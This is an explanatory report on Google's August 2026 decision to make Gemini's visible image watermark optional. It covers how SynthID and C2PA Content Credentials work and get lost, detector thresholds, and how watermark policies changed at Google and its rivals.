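# Google's August 2026 Gemini update that made the visible watermark on AI images optional

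## What changed in August 2026, and the three marks on a Gemini image

Gemini, Google's AI chatbot, can also make pictures, videos and songs. Until the summer of 2026, most people's Gemini images came with a small sparkle in the bottom-right corner to show that AI had made them. On 14 August 2026, Google made this visible watermark optional. Thurrott (2026) reported that day that users can now turn it off with a setting named Media watermark, except in countries where the law requires the mark. Google kept two other marks, both invisible: a signal hidden in the pixels and a signed record stored in the file.

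The setting applies to the output of Google's Nano Banana image models, its Omni video model and its Lyria music model. Flow, Google's AI video-making tool, received the same switch. Google Search was to follow, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini*. The choice affects only what a user makes from then on, so older pictures keep their sparkle.

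All of these marks establish provenance, meaning where a picture came from and what people have done to it since. A mark that the maker adds at the start does not depend on the picture having flaws, whereas detection software has to inspect an unmarked picture for signs of AI. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) argue in *SynthID-Image*, Google DeepMind's technical account of its hidden watermark, that such software is generally less reliable, and that even a correct "yes" from it would not show which company's model made the picture. They also expect this kind of detection to get harder as the pictures get better.

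Josh Woodward, the Google vice-president who runs Gemini, described the August change as a balance between creative control and safety. Gizmodo's *Google Opens the Gates of AI Slop Hell* was hostile to it. (AI slop is a disparaging name for low-effort AI-made content published in bulk.) Neither disputes which marks stayed in the file, but they disagree about how useful those marks are to someone who is only looking at the picture. That depends on how each mark works and how it gets lost.

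### What each mark can do

| Mark | Who can perceive it | What a viewer needs | Ordinary handling that destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark (the sparkle) | Anyone who looks at the corner and knows the symbol | Nothing | Cropping the corner or covering it up |
| Invisible watermark (SynthID) | Nobody by eye; a detector can read it | Gemini or one of Google's Search tools, plus a copy of the picture | Usually nothing, though many alterations in a row can defeat the detector |
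| Content Credentials (C2PA metadata) | Nobody by looking at the picture; software can read the record | Gemini or another compatible reader, plus a file that still has its metadata | A screenshot, an upload to most social platforms, or a program that drops metadata |

The sparkle is a small Gemini icon. Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026), which reported the setting three weeks before its release, called the icon unsightly and said it sometimes covered an important part of the picture and was easy to remove. These criticisms are true, but a viewer can read the sparkle without a tool or any prior suspicion about the image. Gemini gained a checking function in November 2025, and TechRadar's *You can now ask the Gemini app if an image was made* describes trying it on a picture just made with Nano Banana Pro, the more capable version of the image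 model. The reviewer reported that Gemini found the invisible watermark, and added that the sparkle was "a dead giveaway, anyway".

Gowal and colleagues at Google call visible watermarks ineffective "in the age of deep learning" because software can now erase them automatically. That criticism seems fair if the sparkle is meant to stop people who want to deceive, but it applies much less to people who download a picture and post it without thinking about the marks.

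The invisible watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023. One neural network makes tiny changes across the pixels of a finished picture, and another looks for the pattern those changes form. By November 2025 Google had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content with SynthID, according to Kohli and Richardson's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (2025). Anyone with a suitable Google account can check for the mark by signing in to Gemini, uploading the file and asking a question such as "Is this AI-generated?" (Google, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*). Other companies have begun to use SynthID, but Gemini recognises only the marks that come from Google's own tools.

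Gowal and colleagues tested how well the hidden signal survives editing. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common edits, including rotations, flips, brightness changes, added noise and overlaid text. They set the detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in a thousand. At that setting, it found the mark 99.98% of the time, and 99.72% of the time when every edit was at its harshest. These results are very good, but they are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google supplies to outside partners, on photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. The researchers did not measure Gemini's version on Gemini's own pictures in this test. The edits were also everyday ones, which are easier to withstand than a deliberate attempt to destroy the watermark.

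Content Credentials are a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of how it was made and edited. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Google. Google began attaching the record to Nano Banana Pro images in November 2025. When present, the record contains far more detail than the other marks. A user who checks a file in Gemini can see which company signed the record, the file's edit history and whether AI played a part. Because the record is signed, the check returns an error if somebody alters the file without properly updating the record.

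A file can lose its credentials because they are stored alongside the picture data rather than in it. Gowal and colleagues observe that metadata is "often stripped accidentally".

A sparkle, a SynthID match or a record signed by Google is good evidence that Google's AI was used to make or edit a picture, but the absence of all three proves very little. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions*, from a group that promotes Content Credentials, compares a picture without them to a cereal box with no nutrition label, where the shopper doesn't know what is inside. Android Authority pointed out in July that ChatGPT and Midjourney put no visible watermark on their pictures, so a missing sparkle never showed that a photograph was real.

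Google's AI may have created or edited an image even if Gemini detects no SynthID watermark in it. Google's help page says the detector can miss the watermark after many alterations, and that a very simple picture or a very small edit may not carry a detectable one. Yet earlier on the same page, Google carelessly tells users that if Gemini detects no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the image.

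### One picture, from Gemini to a social feed

Suppose someone in a country with no law requiring a visible mark asks Gemini for a realistic picture of a city bus in floodwater. The new picture will have SynthID and Content Credentials, and it will also have the visible sparkle if the setting is on. In an announcement reproduced in Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026), the Gemini team promised that the two hidden marks "will always stay embedded in the background". Google can keep that promise for the file that Gemini hands over, but it has no control over what happens to the file afterwards.

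When a user clicks the download button, they get the original file, which should still have all its original marks. Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps* gives the resolution as 1K for free users and 2K for subscribers. Anyone who receives an exact copy of this file can read the full signed record.

Next the user crops off the bottom of the picture, perhaps to fit a phone screen, which removes the sparkle. SynthID should remain, because the pattern runs through the whole picture and Google built it to withstand this sort of edit. The effect on the Content Credentials depends on the cropping program. An editor that supports the standard adds the crop to the history and signs the new version. One that does not may discard the record, or may leave the old record attached to a picture it no longer matches, in which case Gemini reports the credentials as invalid.

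A friend who receives the cropped picture in a chat might then take a screenshot to pass it on. The phone copies what is on the display into a new file, which does not carry the original credentials, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative. SynthID probably survives because it is in the pixels. The same group lists screen capture among the changes that invisible watermarks survive, and Google advises people checking a screenshot to crop tightly around the picture for the best accuracy, which suggests that the mark can still be detected. This is not certain, because the detection rates that Gowal and colleagues publish cover changes of colour, noise, overlay, quality and geometry, and combinations of them, but include no separate figure for screenshots.

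The lost record can in principle be recovered. The C2PA standard allows a service to look up a stripped file's credentials in a database, using either an identifier in an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a short code computed from the picture itself. In *Durable Content Credentials*, the Content Authenticity Initiative accepts that signed metadata alone, or a watermark alone, may not be enough to stop misinformation, and presents measures of this kind as the remedy. They are not much help for the flooded bus, because Gemini does not read credentials stored outside the file, and a viewer who relies on Gemini still would not see the record.

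Finally, the friend posts the screenshot. Gizmodo notes that most social media services strip some or all of the metadata from uploads, but here taking the screenshot had already removed it. The platform may also shrink and compress the picture, and SynthID should usually survive this. The posted picture therefore has no visible watermark and no signed record, but very likely still has the invisible SynthID signal in its pixels.

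The August setting made no difference to this picture, because the crop would have removed the sparkle anyway. Without the crop, a sparkle left on would have survived the screenshot and the upload, and it would have been visible to everyone who scrolled past. With the sparkle turned off, the same post would have reached the same people with only SynthID. The sparkle is easy to remove, but it outlasts the signed record if nobody does so. The new setting therefore matters for pictures whose makers wouldn't have bothered to crop them. Some of those makers want a clean picture for a birthday card or a slide. Others would have been content to let strangers mistake the flood for a real one, but not keen enough to edit the file.

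### A glance and a check

Someone who sees the flooded bus picture without its sparkle can still find out where it came from. TechRadar (2026) advised after the change that the easiest way is to upload the picture to Gemini and ask. Search Engine Journal noted that Google's Search tools, including Lens and "About this image", can also do this. In Gemini, the viewer has to save or screenshot the picture, sign in, upload it and ask, one file at a time, and Google limits users to roughly 10 image checks in any 24 hours. This is manageable for a reporter with a single doubtful photograph but impractical for someone reading a social feed, who may pass more than ten pictures in a minute.

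The quota is probably the smaller problem, since Google could raise it at any time. The other problem is that viewers could see the sparkle without suspecting anything, but they have to suspect the picture of the flooded bus before they upload it for a check, and a convincing picture gives them no reason to.

The change is easy to overstate, because a small icon in a corner informs only people who notice it and know what it means, and it doesn't appear on images whose makers cropped it out or used another company's model. Woodward defends the change by saying that the information is still available to anyone who asks Gemini or Search. Gizmodo complains that people are losing the ability to recognise AI images "at face value". They can both be right. How much the change matters then depends on what is lost when viewers must run a check to learn what they used to see at a glance, which neither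 of them measured.

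## 2023 to early 2025: Google relies on marks that people cannot see

Google began marking AI pictures on 29 August 2023 with SynthID, an invisible watermark, and added the visible sparkle later. In *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*, Gowal and Kohli (2023) announced a test version for a limited number of customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for companies that build with AI. The test version worked on pictures from Imagen, one of Google's image generators at the time.

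The announcement gives Google's reasons for hiding the mark. Anyone with basic editing tools can crop out a small watermark in a corner, and a large one, such as a logo across the whole picture, looks bad in creative or commercial work. People can also delete metadata, and editing software can lose it. A signal in the pixels seemed to avoid these problems, although Gowal and Kohli warned that it "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations".

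These are good reasons to add an invisible watermark but weaker reasons to leave out a visible one, since Gowal and Kohli were also worried about people who spread false information unintentionally. Google gave the first detector to the same cloud customers who were making the pictures, so a stranger who came across an Imagen picture in 2023 could not check it for the invisible watermark.

OpenAI had already tried a visible mark. Its DALL-E 2 image generator added what users called "coloured squares" to each picture. OpenAI told users they were allowed to remove the squares, according to a 2025 paper on SynthID by Gowal and colleagues.

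### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID marks an image after the generator has made it. An encoder network changes the pixels to add a pattern, and a decoder network looks for that pattern. The decoder doesn't need the original image or the prompt.

Some rival methods build the watermark into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality. Gowal and colleagues decided against this because such a watermark depends on the particular generator. Google has many image models and keeps replacing them, so it would have needed a growing collection of detectors. An encoder that accepts any finished picture can serve all of the models, but it has to alter that picture, and the user has to wait for the extra step. Google aimed to add less than 10% to generation time.

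The two networks learn together. In each round of training, the encoder marks a picture, the training program applies a random edit, and the decoder tries to detect whether the result carries a mark. The edits include cropping, resizing and compression, which phones and social media services routinely do to pictures. When the decoder makes a mistake, the training program adjusts both networks. The encoder gradually learns to make changes that survive the edits, and the decoder learns to recognise what remains of them.

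Gowal and colleagues write the goal as an optimisation problem:

*Minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.*

Here x is the original picture, f is the encoder, g is the decoder and τ is a random edit. The labels +1 and −1 mean "marked" and "unmarked", and the penalty ℓ is high when the decoder's answer is wrong. The first term penalizes missed marks, and the second penalizes false detections. The unmarked picture is edited too, which should keep the decoder from classifying traces of compression as a watermark. The final condition limits d, the visible difference between the original and marked pictures, to ε, the most that Google will accept.

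The formula is a simplification, because the researchers combined several penalties, including one that ties the pattern to the picture it marks. Without that penalty, somebody could copy the watermark from an AI picture and paste it onto a real photograph.

### Quality, robustness and payload

A watermark can also carry a message, called the payload, which might identify the model or customer that produced the picture. Message length, resistance to editing and invisibility trade off against one another. A stronger signal survives more editing and leaves room for a longer message, but people are more likely to see it. Gowal and colleagues remark that the problem becomes trivial if the watermark doesn't have to be invisible.

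The researchers also compared SynthID-O, the partner version of SynthID, with other watermarks. StegaStamp, a method from 2020, was detectable in every test picture after they added noise, even at the harshest setting. But it left the most visible flaws of any method they tested, and the detector found it in only about a quarter of pictures after edits such as rotations and flips. Another method, WAM, recovered its message more accurately than SynthID-O in a few categories of edit, but its message is only 32 bits long, compared with 136 bits for SynthID-O.

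A long message is fragile because one wrong bit can spoil it. SynthID-O read 99.59% of individual bits correctly across the range of edits. If errors struck each bit independently, all 136 bits would be correct only about 57% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since errors are likely to cluster in a few badly damaged pictures, and a designer can repeat information so that the message survives some errors. Still, this fragility helps explain why SynthID treats detecting a watermark and reading its message as separate problems. In pictures that had been through the harshest combinations of edits, the researchers detected the watermark about 92% of the time by counting correct bits in the message, and 98% of the time with the dedicated detection score.

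Invisibility is harder to measure because the usual automatic scores can miss small but obvious flaws, so Google used people. During development, team members looked at the original and the marked version side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team usually aimed for a success rate close to chance, between 40% and 60%. In a more realistic test, outside raters looked for flaws in one picture at a time, without knowing whether it carried a watermark. The published comparison used 10,000 of these ratings per method, on 1,000 pictures from Imagen, and SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. Google was testing its own product, but the design seems reasonable.

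The plainest pictures are the hardest to mark. A flat logo, a smooth gradient or a sparse drawing has very little of the detail that can hide small changes in a photograph of, for example, a flooded street. The designers can accept a weaker signal in such pictures or leave the plainest of them unmarked. This is why Google warns on its help page that a very simple picture may have no detectable watermark.

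### Where to set the threshold

The decoder gives each picture a score, and Google has to choose how high the score must be for a picture to count as marked. To set this threshold, engineers run the finished decoder on a large set of unmarked pictures and see how many score above each possible value. The share that score above the chosen threshold is the false-positive rate.

Gowal and colleagues used a false alarm rate of 0.1% in their tests. They do not say what rate Google uses in its products, so these numbers are only an illustration. At 0.1%, one million unmarked pictures would produce about 1,000 false alarms. How much these matter depends on how many marked pictures are in the same collection. The table uses an assumed detection rate of 99.72% for marked pictures, which SynthID-O achieved when every edit was at its harshest.

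| Marked pictures mixed in with 1,000,000 unmarked ones | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99,720 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 9,972 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 997 | 1,000 | 50% |

The same detector is very trustworthy in the first row and no better than a coin toss in the last. A reporter who uploads one suspicious picture is probably closer to the first row, because a suspicious picture is more likely to have a watermark. A company that scans everything people post could be closer to the last. This matters in practice because the researchers expect detectors eventually to check most of the content people share on the web.

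Google could set a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the million unmarked pictures would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 1,000, but the detector would miss more marked pictures. It would miss the most heavily edited ones first, because editing tends to weaken the signal and lower the score.

A working detector also has to use the same threshold for every picture, because its operator can't know which edits somebody has made. Gowal and colleagues complain that earlier studies neglected this constraint. A researcher who picks a new threshold for each kind of edit will get better results than any real product could.

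A detector can report a watermark, no watermark or an uncertain result by comparing a picture's score with those of known marked and unmarked pictures. Suppose Google keeps 9,999 unmarked pictures for comparison, and only nine of them score as high as the picture under test. The paper's formula adds one to both numbers, which gives 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%. Such a high score would be very unusual for an unmarked picture, so the detector can report a watermark. The same calculation with marked pictures shows whether the score would be unusually low for one of them. If so, the detector can report no watermark. If the score would be unusual for neither group, the detector can report an uncertain result. Google's 2023 tool had a similar middle answer, "Digital watermark possibly detected", with advice to treat the picture with caution.

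### Why Google restricted the detector

Someone with unlimited use of a detector can learn to beat it. They can change a few pixels, check the picture again, keep any change that weakens the result, and repeat until the detector no longer finds the watermark. An attacker could also use the same method to adjust a real photograph until the detector reports a watermark, and then dismiss the photograph as AI-made.

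An attacker doesn't need to make every attempt on Google's system. Gowal and colleagues describe attacks in which somebody trains a substitute detector and practises on that, since changes that fool one network often fool another. Publishing the decoder would be worse, because an attacker could then calculate which pixels to change. Google also has a reason to control access to the encoder, because an attacker could use it to get the same picture with and without the watermark, and the difference between the two is the watermark.

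Google does not claim that SynthID can withstand all of this. The researchers call perfect security impossible and say that training a network against the worst possible edits "remains largely unsolved". They aimed to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to carry out in bulk. They can update the decoder when a new attack appears, but they cannot recall pictures already on the internet, so any weakness in an old watermark stays in those pictures.

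The secrecy made the watermark useless to people who couldn't check for it, and Google widened access slowly. *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) announced a checking website in May 2025, which Google tested with journalists and other media professionals. In October the researchers still described the service as available to "trusted testers", and Google added the check to the Gemini app in November. The researchers suggest limiting the number of queries as one defence, and Gemini's daily quota has that effect, whatever Google's reason for it.

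### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials follow a public standard, so anyone can write software to check them without a secret detector. C2PA released the first version of the standard in December 2021, about 20 months before Google announced SynthID.

The record for the flooded bus begins with a set of statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. The standard requires two of them (C2PA, 2025). One lists what the signer says happened to the picture, such as "created" or "edited", and can identify an AI system as the creator. The other ties the record to one specific file.

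That tie is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from the data in a file. The same data always give the same code, but changing even one pixel gives a completely different one. Finding a second picture with the same code is practically impossible. The program that creates the record calculates the hash of the bus picture and stores it among the assertions.

The program then lists the assertions, with a separate hash for each, and signs the list. C2PA's specification calls this list the claim, and the assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest. Only the signer holds the private key needed to make the signature, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A digital certificate connects the key to a named organisation, much as a web browser uses a certificate to confirm that it has reached a bank's real site. The signer can also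 add a time-stamp from an independent service, so that the record stays valid after the certificate expires. Finally, the program stores the manifest in the image file.

Software that reads the file repeats these calculations:

1. It uses the public key to check that nobody has changed the claim since the signer signed it.
2. It recalculates the hash of each assertion and compares it with the one in the claim.
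3. It recalculates the hash of the picture and compares it with the one in the record.
4. It checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on a list of trusted ones.

The last check is necessary because anybody can create a key and sign a false record. Such a record could pass the first three checks, which would make it "valid" but not "trusted" under the specification. Even a trusted record can be wrong. C2PA says the system shows who signed a statement and whether anyone has tampered with it, not whether the statement is true.

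If a program that does not support the standard crops the bus picture but keeps the old manifest, the picture will no longer match the hash in the record. The program cannot fix the record by adding the new hash, because that would break the signature, and it would need Google's private key to sign the record again. A program that supports the standard can sign the new version with its own key.

The hash stops matching after innocent and dishonest changes alike, whether a social network has made a slightly smaller copy of a picture or someone has painted a second bus into it. C2PA itself says that platforms routinely remove or corrupt Content Credentials in this way. SynthID's designers, by contrast, worked to make it survive such changes and accepted some wrong answers in return.

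Deleting the record altogether is even easier. The manifest contains a hash of the picture, but nothing in the picture refers to the manifest, so deleting it changes no pixels and leaves a file that looks as if it never had a record. A missing record is not suspicious, because using the standard is optional, as C2PA's explainer points out. If somebody uses a fingerprint to recover a deleted record, C2PA recommends that a person review the result, because fingerprints can match pictures that are merely similar.

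### Google joins C2PA

Google joined C2PA's steering committee on 8 February 2024, alongside companies such as Adobe, Microsoft and Sony. C2PA (2024) announced that Google was "actively exploring" how to use Content Credentials in its products, but Google did not promise at that point to attach them to its AI pictures.

Google at first planned mostly to read C2PA records that others had made. Richardson (2024) wrote in *How we’re increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, published that September, that Google had helped to develop version 2.1 of the standard, which has stricter checks against tampering. Google would soon show people the C2PA information in Search, through "About this image", and had begun to use it in its advertising systems. Richardson, who runs trust and safety at Google, added that there was "no silver bullet solution for all content online".

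Google began attaching the records to Gemini's own pictures in November 2025, 21 months after it joined the committee. On 20 November, Kohli and Richardson announced that pictures from Nano Banana Pro would carry them from that week in the Gemini app, Vertex AI and Google Ads. By then Gemini was also putting the sparkle in the corner of its pictures, the kind of mark that Gowal and Kohli had called insufficient in 2023.

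## May 2025 to June 2026: Google adds a visible mark, then exempts some users

On 30 April 2025, Google began letting people edit photographs in the Gemini app by describing the change they wanted. In *Upload and edit your images directly in the Gemini app*, it promised SynthID on every result and said it was also "experimenting with adding a visible watermark" to all Gemini images.

In *Google rolling out native AI image editing in the Gemini app*, Li (2025) described the test mark as the letters "ai" in a pill-shaped box in the bottom-right corner. The sparkle came later. The technology site BGR called the experiment late but welcome, because most people wouldn't know how to detect an invisible watermark or wouldn't care.

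In May 2025 Google introduced Veo 3, a video model that also generates matching speech and sound, without any visible mark. On 30 May it added the word "Veo" to the bottom-right corner of all videos except those that subscribers to Ultra, its most expensive plan, made in Flow, as it announced in *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025). Users had made millions of Veo 3 videos within days of the launch, according to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder, which reported the figure, found it odd that Google had not marked the videos from the start, since the company knew how convincing they could be.

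Josh Woodward called the Veo mark "a first step" while Google worked to give more people access to its SynthID detector, according to Mashable's *Google’s visible watermark on Veo 3 videos is practically invisible* (2025). Only early testers could use the detector then, so a visible mark gave everyone else a way to identify Veo videos.

By late August 2025, Google had gone from testing the visible watermark on images to requiring it. In *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade*, Sharon and Brichtova (2025) introduced the first Nano Banana model and stated, without mentioning any exceptions, that all images created or edited in the Gemini app would carry a visible watermark as well as SynthID.

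Google introduced the exceptions on 20 November, with Nano Banana Pro. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* said the mark, by now the Gemini sparkle, would stay on pictures from free users and subscribers to the mid-priced Pro plan, to make them easier to recognise as Google's AI work. Google removed it for Ultra subscribers and in AI Studio, its website for developers, because professionals needed a "clean visual canvas". Ars Technica's *Google’s new Nano Banana Pro uses Gemini 3 power* (2025) observed that this made it slightly harder to tell that a picture came from AI.

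Kohli and Richardson announced Gemini's SynthID check on the same day, so Google began to withdraw the visible mark just as it gave the public a way to detect the invisible one. The timing fits Woodward's talk of a first step, although Google cited professional work, not the new check, as its reason for the exemption.

### Who got the mark

| Product | Plan or account | Visible mark under Google's rules |
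|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, pictures | Free or Pro | Sparkle |
| Gemini app, pictures | Ultra | None from 20 November 2025 |
| AI Studio, pictures | Developers | None from 20 November 2025, though some users still reported a sparkle |
| Gemini app, videos | All plans in May 2025 | "Veo" |
| Flow, videos | Pro | "Veo" |
| Flow, videos | Ultra | None |

Some paying users could therefore make unmarked videos more than 14 months before the Media watermark setting arrived, and unmarked pictures almost nine months before. The exemption also became broader. In May 2025, Ultra subscribers had to use Flow, a tool for filmmakers, to avoid the Veo mark. In November, pictures they made in the ordinary Gemini app also had no visible mark.

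Ultra cost $249.99 a month in June 2025, or about $3,000 a year (Kumar, 2025, *Google Veo 3 coming to India soon*). Developers could avoid the visible mark without Ultra by requesting pictures through the Gemini API, which lets their own programs use Google's models, and paying for what they used. *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model* (Fortin and Raisinghani) told these developers that every picture would contain SynthID, and mentioned no visible mark.

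Google had said in November that images made in AI Studio would have no sparkle, but users on Google's developer forum complained of finding one. A reply advised them to link a paid API key to remove it. Google may have meant to exempt only paying developers, but its announcement did not mention that condition.

The Decoder thought that letting people pay to avoid the mark raised questions about how responsibly Google was releasing its models. The best defence of the exemption is that professionals are less likely to use the tools to deceive people. Pixel Envy's *On A.I. Video Watermarks*, a blog commentary on Google and OpenAI, accepts that this may be true but gives a more commercial explanation for the design: a large, explicit label would make people less willing to post the videos, so the companies keep the mark small and sell its removal to professionals in their most expensive plans.

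This explanation fits the prices and the small logos, but so does Google's own account, since a filmmaker has good reason to want a frame without a watermark. The rule was still a poor way to separate honest users from dishonest ones. It ignored what a picture showed, so a free user's cartoon got a sparkle while an Ultra subscriber's realistic image of a flooded bus did not. An organised fraud or a political campaign could easily afford a subscription of $250 a month.

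The exemptions also meant that, from November 2025, even viewers who knew the sparkle well could no longer conclude that an image without it came from somewhere other than Gemini.

### Viewers could hardly see the Veo mark

Soon after Google added the Veo mark, journalists complained that it was too faint. Mashable's staff made a test video and took a few seconds to find the pale lettering, even though they were looking for it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, told Mashable that most people scrolling quickly through a social feed were unlikely to notice it. Negar Kamali, who studies how well people detect AI content at the Kellogg School of Management, contrasted it with the prominent watermarks on Getty Images photographs. Kamali suggested that platforms could put a note beside a picture telling people to check for a watermark, so that they would learn to look for one.

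Kumar also found the mark easy to miss and reported criticism that it was more visible in some scenes than in others. Google's spokesperson told Mashable only that Veo videos had both a visible mark and SynthID, which did not address the complaint about size.

These were expert opinions and one newsroom's trial, and nobody had measured how many viewers missed the mark. In mid-June 2025, a viral eight-second clip seemed to show a motorcyclist falling into a water-filled pothole in Mexico City, behind a TV reporter in a yellow raincoat. Internet users took it for real television news although the Veo logo was in the bottom-right corner, according to Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025).

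The people it fooled may have overlooked the logo, or they may have seen it and not known what Veo was. A larger logo would help only those who overlooked it. Pixel Envy proposed a larger, more explicit mark, with words such as "A.I. generated by Google Veo". By that standard, the "ai" box in Google's April test was better than the sparkle, because viewers could understand it without knowing Google's symbols.

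The sparkle was easy to overlook as well. Kingston, in *Generated watermarks*, a thread on Google's developer forum about an older Gemini model, asked why pictures requested through the API had a prominent watermark from another company when those from AI Studio were clean. A reply explained that AI Studio pictures did have a mark, a star-like shape in the lower-right corner. Kingston had apparently missed it while comparing pictures specifically for their watermarks. (Another user suspected that the other company's mark came from an outside image service that the model had linked to by mistake.)

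Farid and Kamali also warned that people could easily crop or edit out a small visible mark. Farid thought SynthID much harder to remove.

### Creators found the sparkle in their way

People who made pictures and videos for a living, or hoped to, had the opposite complaint, that the mark was too visible. In one workflow, it also caused problems beyond spoiling a corner.

Flow can turn still pictures into video. The user supplies the first frame, the last frame or both, and the video model generates the movement. Google's *Flow Help Centre* calls this feature "Frames to video". The model has to identify what is in the picture and determine how it should move, and a sparkle in the corner is part of its input.

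In the developer forum post *forced visible STAR watermark breaks Gemini Nano Banana Pro*, Lashari reported that Flow treated the sparkle as an object in the scene. The sparkle stayed in the shot, moved or changed shape between frames, and broke the video's continuity. Lashari had the same trouble when using one marked picture to generate a wider version of the scene. SynthID had caused no such problem, and Lashari described the visible mark as a recent change that had broken a working process. When a forum member asked for the exact prompt, another user answered that the prompt was irrelevant because the mark appeared on every picture.

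This is one creator's bug report, and no one who replied confirmed or denied what happened inside Flow. It is easy to believe, though, because Google advises people using another Flow feature, which takes pictures of people or products as references, to put them on a plain background so that the model can capture what matters. A bright star in the corner is the sort of clutter this advice is meant to prevent. The result was bad for viewers too, because they can't recognize a sparkle that drifts and changes shape as a sign that the video came from AI.

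Google could not satisfy both groups by resizing the mark, because a larger one would have answered Farid and Kamali but made Lashari's videos worse. The Ultra exemption helped creators who could pay for it but did not help viewers. According to Android Authority, removing the sparkle was among the ten most common requests when Woodward asked for complaints about Gemini in July 2026.

In March 2026, PiunikaWeb reported that Ultra subscribers in several regions were suddenly getting the Veo mark on all their videos, although their plan advertised output without it. A volunteer on Google's support forum blamed a 5 March update. The volunteer wrote that Google was merging several of its creative tools into one system, which sometimes failed to recognise Ultra accounts and applied the Pro rules instead.

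The volunteer also suggested that Gemini might be forcing the mark on users in the European Union and the United Kingdom because of the EU's AI Act. That seems doubtful, because the Act is not law in the United Kingdom and the Flow help page Google issued after the August change lists neither place among those where the mark is automatic. Google had not confirmed either explanation. The fault shows a practical weakness of the tier rule, which relied on the system to identify a customer's plan correctly before marking or exempting a video.

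### What other companies did

OpenAI followed almost the same course with Sora, its video service. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) said on 30 September that every video would have a visible watermark at launch, along with C2PA metadata. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the safety document for the new model, specified a moving watermark on downloaded videos. A moving mark is harder to miss or crop out than a pale word in one corner.

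The universal rule lasted less than two weeks. Around 11 October, the mark disappeared without official announcement from videos that ChatGPT Pro subscribers had made from text prompts, according to Roboin Blog (2025). It disappeared from their older videos too, whereas Google's later setting affected only new ones. ChatGPT Pro cost $200 a month, so OpenAI and Google charged similar prices for much the same privilege.

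The forum post *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* reports tests of downloaded Sora videos that found C2PA metadata only in those without the visible mark. If those tests were representative, Sora users got either the visible mark or the metadata, while Google kept its invisible watermark in everything.

Some Sora customers also disliked the visible mark. In *Why Watermarks Devalue AI Products and Should Be Removed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user said that the mark made a paid product feel "crippled" and that invisible watermarks worked better.

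By March 2026 OpenAI was promising less. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said that "many outputs" carried a moving watermark with the creator's name. Sora had begun to let people make videos from photographs of family and friends, but these would always have a watermark when shared. This rule was more sensible than Google's, because it depended on how much harm the video could do and not only on what the customer paid. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April, so there was little time to see how well the rule worked.

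Microsoft lets users of its office software, Microsoft 365, decide whether their AI pictures get a visible watermark, while an organisation's IT administrator decides for video and audio. Microsoft adds information to the metadata whether or not a file gets a watermark.

Google was stricter about still images than its best-known rivals, ChatGPT and Midjourney, which added no visible mark. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT users who want one have to ask for it in the prompt. OpenAI relied instead on Content Credentials, which it had been attaching to images since 2024. On 19 May 2026 it also added Google's invisible watermark, as it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

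From then on, new ChatGPT pictures and free Gemini users' Nano Banana Pro pictures both carried SynthID and Content Credentials, which are hidden, but only the Gemini pictures also had a visible sparkle. If competition influenced Google's decision in August, competition over pictures probably mattered more than competition over videos. Anyone who disliked the sparkle could use ChatGPT to make a picture without a visible mark, but OpenAI had charged $200 a month for Sora videos without one, and by May 2026 it no longer offered Sora.

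## July and August 2026: Google makes the visible mark optional, and Gizmodo objects

On 8 July 2026 Josh Woodward, the head of Gemini, asked people on X what they were surprised Gemini still couldn't do well, and what Google "should have fixed a long time ago". The post drew more than 1,400 replies in 12 hours and over 1,700 by the next morning, according to The News International's *Google admits biggest Gemini app problems, promises major fixes* (2026). Woodward said he had read them all, and on 9 July he published a ranked list of the top ten requests with Google's answer to each.

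### A complaint in sixth place

The top request in 9to5Google's *Google asks for Gemini app feedback & details top 10 requests* was for Gemini to work more reliably with Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. Removing the watermark from Nano Banana pictures came sixth. Woodward replied that the team would discuss it later that day and see what it could adjust "while navigating AI rules, which vary by country".

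This was more cautious than most of the other answers. Woodward simply promised to fix the mobile app's scrolling, for example. Google flatly refused the tenth request, to change Gemini's limits on pictures of celebrities. Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) joked that people who make deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) might prefer other companies' models. The watermark and the celebrity limits are both safeguards, and Google was willing to consider relaxing only the watermark. That seems sensible, because a convincing fake of a real person can hurt that person even if it has a visible watermark.

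The list is weak evidence of how many people wanted the mark gone, because Woodward ranked the requests but gave no counts. If each of the 1,700 replies made a single request, the sixth item could have had at most 283 supporters, since each of the five above it had at least as many. Some people probably made several requests in one reply, which would raise that limit. The replies also came from people who follow Gemini closely enough to answer a Google executive on X, so they probably included few people who only see Gemini's images in a social feed.

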